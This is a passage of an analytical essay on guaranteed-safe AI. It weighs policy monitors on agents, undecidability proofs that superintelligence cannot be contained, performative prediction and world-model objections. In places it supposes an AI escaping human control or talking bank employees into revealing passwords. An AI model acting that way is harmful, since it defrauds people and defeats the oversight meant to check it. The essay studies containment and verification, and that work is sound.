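Omohundro replies under Ammann's essay that people don't need AI systems with their own goals. He says an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. But the loop doesn't need an AI with goals, because the person who writes the loop supplies one. The table also suggests that people rarely bring problems in a form such an AI would accept.

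The other part of his reply is stronger. He agrees that tools can become agents, and says this is a reason to protect the infrastructure they would act on. If powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, governments could regulate them. But he thinks small models may soon be powerful enough to cause harm even on a phone, where nobody could control what people do with them. A gate on a DNA synthesiser would still check any orders those models placed.

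Developments in 2026 support the prediction that people would turn tools into agents, at least for work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the company's default AI tool for work for the first few months after Codex's release, but by June 2026 staff produced almost all their output with Codex. The Next Web reports that the number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of the year, and that requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. A separate study by Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code.

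Most people still use assistants mainly for conversation. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and Codex's five million weekly users equal less than 0.5% of that number. Agents have become normal for a small, productive group, and it isn't clear how far they will spread beyond it.

Most of these agents are products that OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell because customers get more work done with them, not harmless tools that somebody put a loop around. A rule against amateur loops wouldn't affect them, so the shift is harder to prevent than Hatfield-Dodds's example suggests. But the agents are easier to monitor, because a developer who sells an agent can install a policy monitor for every customer. Someone who writes their own loop can leave the monitor out, and then only the gates on other people's devices remain.

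With the shift to agents, more work passes through tool calls, which a program can check, but people check less of the work themselves. Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request. Over 13 rounds, the user had a dozen chances to notice a false claim. A policy monitor could check in the user's place whether the agent may publish the article, but not whether the claims in it are true.

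### Shared costs and critical infrastructure

Advocates argue that verified systems can compete, partly because developers can share the cost of a world model and specification by reusing them for successive AI systems. If a model of a national grid costs £20 million and eight successive systems use it, the cost per system is £2.5 million, and a company that joins later has less reason to avoid the safety check.

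Sharing a model saves work only among AI systems in the same domain, so it doesn't help with a general assistant, which works in many domains. A model of the grid doesn't reduce the work of modelling a supply chain, except that the modellers may have better tools and more experience. Someone also has to update the grid model when the operator adds a battery or closes a power station.

The other reply is that guarantees for critical infrastructure would be valuable even if they covered nothing else. If power grids, water supplies and transport systems ran on verified software and hardware, a hostile person or AI could do much less damage. ARIA has taken its programme in this direction.

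A commenter under Ammann's essay agrees that better software security would be great but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replies that the leading laboratories can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Even if a laboratory uses a powerful system carefully, thieves might run a copy without any safeguards. This seems a good reason to count computer security as part of AI safety, although a secure laboratory can still release a dangerous model itself.

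Ammann adds that proofs can help rivals trust each other. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, each would want evidence that the other was complying. A certificate could show that a data centre had stayed below the limit, and cryptographic methods could do this without revealing what the data centre had computed. Test results are harder to share, because the inspectors would probably need access to commercial or military secrets. A certificate of compliance would not cover any of the conversations in the usage statistics, but it could affect which AI systems people talk to.

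## Whether the uncovered part can ever be covered

Most of what people ask assistants for comes with no guarantee about the outcome. That could mean three different things:

- Nobody can offer such a guarantee today.
- Nobody could offer one at an acceptable cost, in money or in lost usefulness.
- Nobody could ever offer one, whatever they spent.

The first claim is true of open-ended advice, and Dantas and colleagues found that it also holds for whole tasks that agents carry out. But it can go out of date quickly, as progress with Dafny proofs shows. The second claim depends on prices and on what users will put up with. The third needs an argument that covers every future technology.

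The claim that guarantees are impossible needs careful wording. A verifier that blocks every message never releases a harmful one, so the claim must be that no verifier can be both reliable and useful.

### Programs that no checker can judge

The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this result to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Their paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. The proof has four steps:

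1. Suppose someone has a checker that always finishes and correctly determines, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if *T* stops, so it harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the checker can't exist.

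Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's description. For example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that it is easy to check whether a description has at most 100 states.

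The argument depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop a program if there is reason to predict harm and to allow it otherwise. A guaranteed-safe verifier does not have to allow every harmless output. It could spend a minute on each output, release the output if it has a valid proof by then, and otherwise block it. It would always finish and never release anything that violates the specification according to the world model, but it would also block some harmless outputs.

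Rice's theorem implies that a verifier that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must block infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, someone could add a list of exceptions and get a checker that is always right, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't show whether anyone wants the blocked programs. The program that listed the owners of faulty kettles had a short proof, and so do many other useful programs.

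*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a similar point. No procedure can judge whether an arbitrary program is dangerous, but engineers care about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

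Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction may be hard to accept because coding agents are so useful. A better answer is that a gate can check the AI's output instead of the AI itself. Even an AI that can simulate any program may be asked only for a list of customers, which is easy to check.

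*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It recommends building AI systems from a finite set of operations that already have proofs, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps. This avoids the halting problem, but proofs about the parts don't always carry over to the whole. For example, a single payment of £9,999 may stay within a spending limit that 1,000 such payments together exceed.

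More recent versions of the argument also allow for a verifier that refuses to certify some systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's result that checking an alignment property for every possible input is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. NP-hard means that, in the worst case, the time taken by every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Verifying those networks is therefore possible in principle but can take impractically long. The paper concedes that restricted systems or properties may be easier to verify.

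*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, in any formal framework, some safe AI systems cannot be proven safe. A cautious verifier would block those systems. People would lose their benefits, but blocking them would not be dangerous.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, deal with systems that may refuse to answer, so their result is more relevant to a cautious verifier. They prove that an AI system can have at most two of these properties:

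- It is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI*, an artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself always stops. If the AI answers that it does, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops.

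If the AI answered that the program stops, the answer would be false, so a safe AI can't give it. Because the AI doesn't give that answer, the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the AI can conclude this from the argument, but the AI can never give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that the AI can't, so the AI is not an AGI. This version of the proof assumes that the AI always finishes and gives the same answer each time, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without these assumptions.

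This definition of AGI is extremely demanding, since a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. It would disqualify people too. For example, if Anna never says anything false, she can't answer yes to the question "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?", because her answer would be false. Everyone who trusts her can therefore see that the correct answer is yes. Few people would conclude from this that Anna lacks general intelligence.

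A second AI could solve the problem about the first. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that one can then write a new program that refers to the second AI, and so on. That is true, but each system still fails only on a problem about itself, so someone who needs the answer can ask a different system.

The definition of trust matters because the human's proof starts from the assumption that the AI is safe. If nobody could justify this assumption, the AI might be both safe and general without anyone knowing. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant to justify it, so the theorem applies to a verifier that people have proved sound. Rice's theorem already implied that such a verifier must sometimes answer "don't know". This theorem adds that it must sometimes do so when a person could work out the answer.

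The result still holds when small errors are allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider an AI whose stated probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If this AI always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the AI never commits to an answer about it.

A time limit doesn't avoid the problem either. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within *T* steps. A safe and trusted AI can't reach this conclusion without running for almost *T* steps itself. If *T* is a trillion, the AI can still do the task, but it needs almost a trillion steps, while a person needs only a few lines of reasoning.

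Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that general-purpose systems might plausibly face questions about themselves. Some agents use copies of themselves, so an operator might want to know whether a task involving those copies will ever end. But the operator can stop the task after an hour instead of predicting whether it would end.

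In this theorem, "safe" also means only that a system makes no false claims, so a system can count as safe even if a true answer leads a patient to stop her medicine.

### Advice that changes what it describes

Another argument for impossibility is that a public forecast of people's behaviour can change that behaviour. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues work out when the problem has a solution. They call a forecasting model *performatively stable* if, once it is in use, no other model would better predict the resulting outcomes.

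Suppose an assistant tells a town's drivers each morning how likely the bridge is to jam. If the forecast is 50% or more, they all avoid the bridge and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, they all use the bridge and it jams. Drivers' responses make every forecast wrong, so none is stable. An assistant that learns from the previous day's traffic will keep alternating between 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure.

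A stable forecast does exist if the drivers respond more gradually. Suppose a forecast of *p* leads to a jam with probability

0.8 − 0.5*p*.

The forecast is stable if it equals this probability, at about 53%. An assistant that starts at 80% and repeatedly updates its forecast to match the resulting probability will go to 40%, then 60%, 50% and 55%, and settle near 53%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining always reaches a single stable point if people's response is weak enough. With squared error, weak enough means that the outcome's probability shifts by less than one percentage point for each one-point change in the forecast. If it shifts by a full point, retraining can fail. For example, if a forecast of *p* leads to a jam with probability 1 − *p*, then 50% is stable, but an assistant that starts at 80% will alternate between 80% and 20%. Roughly, a stable point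 exists if the response has no sudden jumps and the error measure is convex (bowl-shaped), even if retraining doesn't find it.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. The prediction may then be accurate partly because it harmed the customer.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may choose at random can be correct on average, even with sudden jumps. On the first bridge, the assistant could toss a coin each morning and announce either 49% or 50%. The bridge would jam on the days with the lower forecast, which is half of them, so the average forecast of 49.5% would be almost exactly right. But drivers would learn nothing useful about the day ahead. Perdomo proves more generally that such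 forecasts can pass demanding tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

A verifier has an easier task than a forecaster because it needs only an upper bound. Suppose the assistant on the first bridge announces that the risk of a jam is *at most* 60%, and drivers react as they would to a forecast of 60%. They stay away, so the risk is zero and the statement is true. A sound bound can therefore exist where no correct forecast does. An announced bound *b* is sound whenever the risk after announcing it is at most *b*. A bound of 100% is always sound, but it is useless.

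The verifier can also assess what would happen if the system released one particular message, as LawZero's design does. This avoids most of the circularity, but the certificate may bring some of it back. If patients stop reading the leaflet because the assistant's advice carries a safety mark, that advice is riskier with the mark than without it. The verifier therefore has to treat the mark as part of the message.

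The remaining difficulty is that people's responses change. The analysis by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that a model produces the same response every time someone deploys it. But drivers who notice that warnings empty the bridge may start to ignore them, and a bound based on last month's traffic would then be wrong. This makes a guarantee about people harder to establish and maintain, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

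### Dangerous plans and accurate models

A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that a world model can include its own uncertainty.

One argument concerns the scenarios that worry people most, in which an AI escapes human control by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably. Such an AI must be able to predict what its actions will do. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if AI systems can be powerful enough to pose a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

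If an AI can reliably talk bank employees into revealing their passwords, the employees' responses to its messages are predictable. This is a good answer to anyone who believes both that AI will outmanoeuvre people and that nobody can predict them. But a verifier needs to be able to predict much more than this AI can.

The AI makes its predictions with a neural network that people can't read, while a world model should be open to inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. An accurate but unreadable model doesn't lessen that doubt.

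The AI can also be very dangerous with predictions that are only usually right. If each step of a ten-step plan works 99% of the time, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. But a 1% error rate per step is 10,000 times too high for a verifier with a tolerance of one in a million. Some attacks need even less accuracy. A scam that fools one person in 1,000 will fool about 1,000 people if it reaches a million.

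Reliable success doesn't always require accurate prediction either. A driver can cross a city without predicting the traffic, because she can change route whenever she reaches a jam. Similarly, an AI could try a second employee if the first refused. Defenders can also use feedback, as with the backup generator for the town's battery, but an assistant usually can't undo the effects of harmful advice.

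Finally, a planner can ignore effects that don't matter to its plan. A burglar needs to know when the guard walks past, but not whether the guard will lose his job afterwards. If the safety specification covers harm to the guard, the verifier has to predict the job loss too. Some harm also involves no plan, such as when a chatbot mistakenly recommends two medicines that are dangerous together.

The reply therefore counts against the claim that nobody could *ever* predict these effects, at least where an AI can bring them about reliably. But it gives little reason to think anyone can turn such predictions into an auditable bound with reasonable effort.

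The other reply, mentioned earlier with Dickson's objection to guarantees for chatbots, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit so that others can dispute them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that it isn't clear that this approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals.

That comparison is fair for methods that offer the same guarantee, but a weaker guarantee can rest on weaker assumptions. For example, keeping an AI off the internet requires assumptions about cables and radio signals, while proving that its advice will harm nobody requires assumptions about everyone who might read it. Even if all methods face the same obstacle, that doesn't show that any of them can overcome it.

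### Open worlds

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raises an objection that faster computers and better proofs wouldn't remove. Ammann's essay quotes his claim that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of what one doesn't know, which he considers impossible. An open world can contain things that the model doesn't represent. For example, a self-driving car's model may let pedestrians and cyclists move in any direction and still omit a kind of vehicle that went on sale last week.

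A nondeterministic model doesn't solve this problem, because it can leave the value of a variable open, such as the temperature of a tank, only if somebody has included that variable. Ammann answers that engineers can still list the states a system must avoid, and can rely on monitoring and a backup when the model fails.

Monitoring works if a surprise shows up in the measurements before it does damage. A fire next to the tank will raise the thermometer reading. But if a patient has started taking a herbal remedy that interacts with her medicine, an assistant may see no sign of it until she is ill.

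Dietterich's objection is convincing against any unconditional claim about outcomes, but it doesn't affect proofs about the output alone, because those hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that concern only the output at the top of their scale of world models, although such specifications require no world model.

Dietterich's 2025 talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* treats safety in open worlds as a continuing task. Operators look for anomalies, near misses and situations outside the conditions the designers intended, and they keep redesigning the system. This approach suits aviation, where pilots can report near misses, but a chatbot's operator will rarely hear from a user who almost took the wrong dose of a drug because of the chatbot's answer.

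Dickson raised a related objection, that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to derive guarantees. Omohundro replied that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists such a set for everything in ordinary experience. He added that engineers have formal models of their own fields, and that experiments and arguments connect these models to fundamental physics.

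Dalrymple and colleagues describe how modellers might use the laws of physics by proving that each simplified description is a sound approximation of a more detailed one, in the way that scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They call this approach very ambitious and expect it to require an immense amount of computation. Even if the laws of physics determine whether a patient will misread a message, nobody can calculate the answer from them. Omohundro's reply therefore counts against the claim that guarantees are impossible in principle, but not the claim that they are impractical.

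Omohundro's stronger reply is that engineers can design systems so that their safety is easy to verify. They then don't need to verify software in general, which people often argue is impossible because of the halting problem. This is a good plan for payment systems and DNA synthesisers, but engineers can't redesign the people who read an assistant's advice.

Engineers can sometimes redesign people's surroundings instead of modelling the people. Suppose a patient's tablets come in a locked dispenser that releases at most one day's dose per day. Engineers could prove that it never releases more, whatever an assistant tells her, without modelling her response. She could still take too few tablets, save them up or buy more elsewhere. No comparable device exists for advice about whether to leave a job or a marriage.
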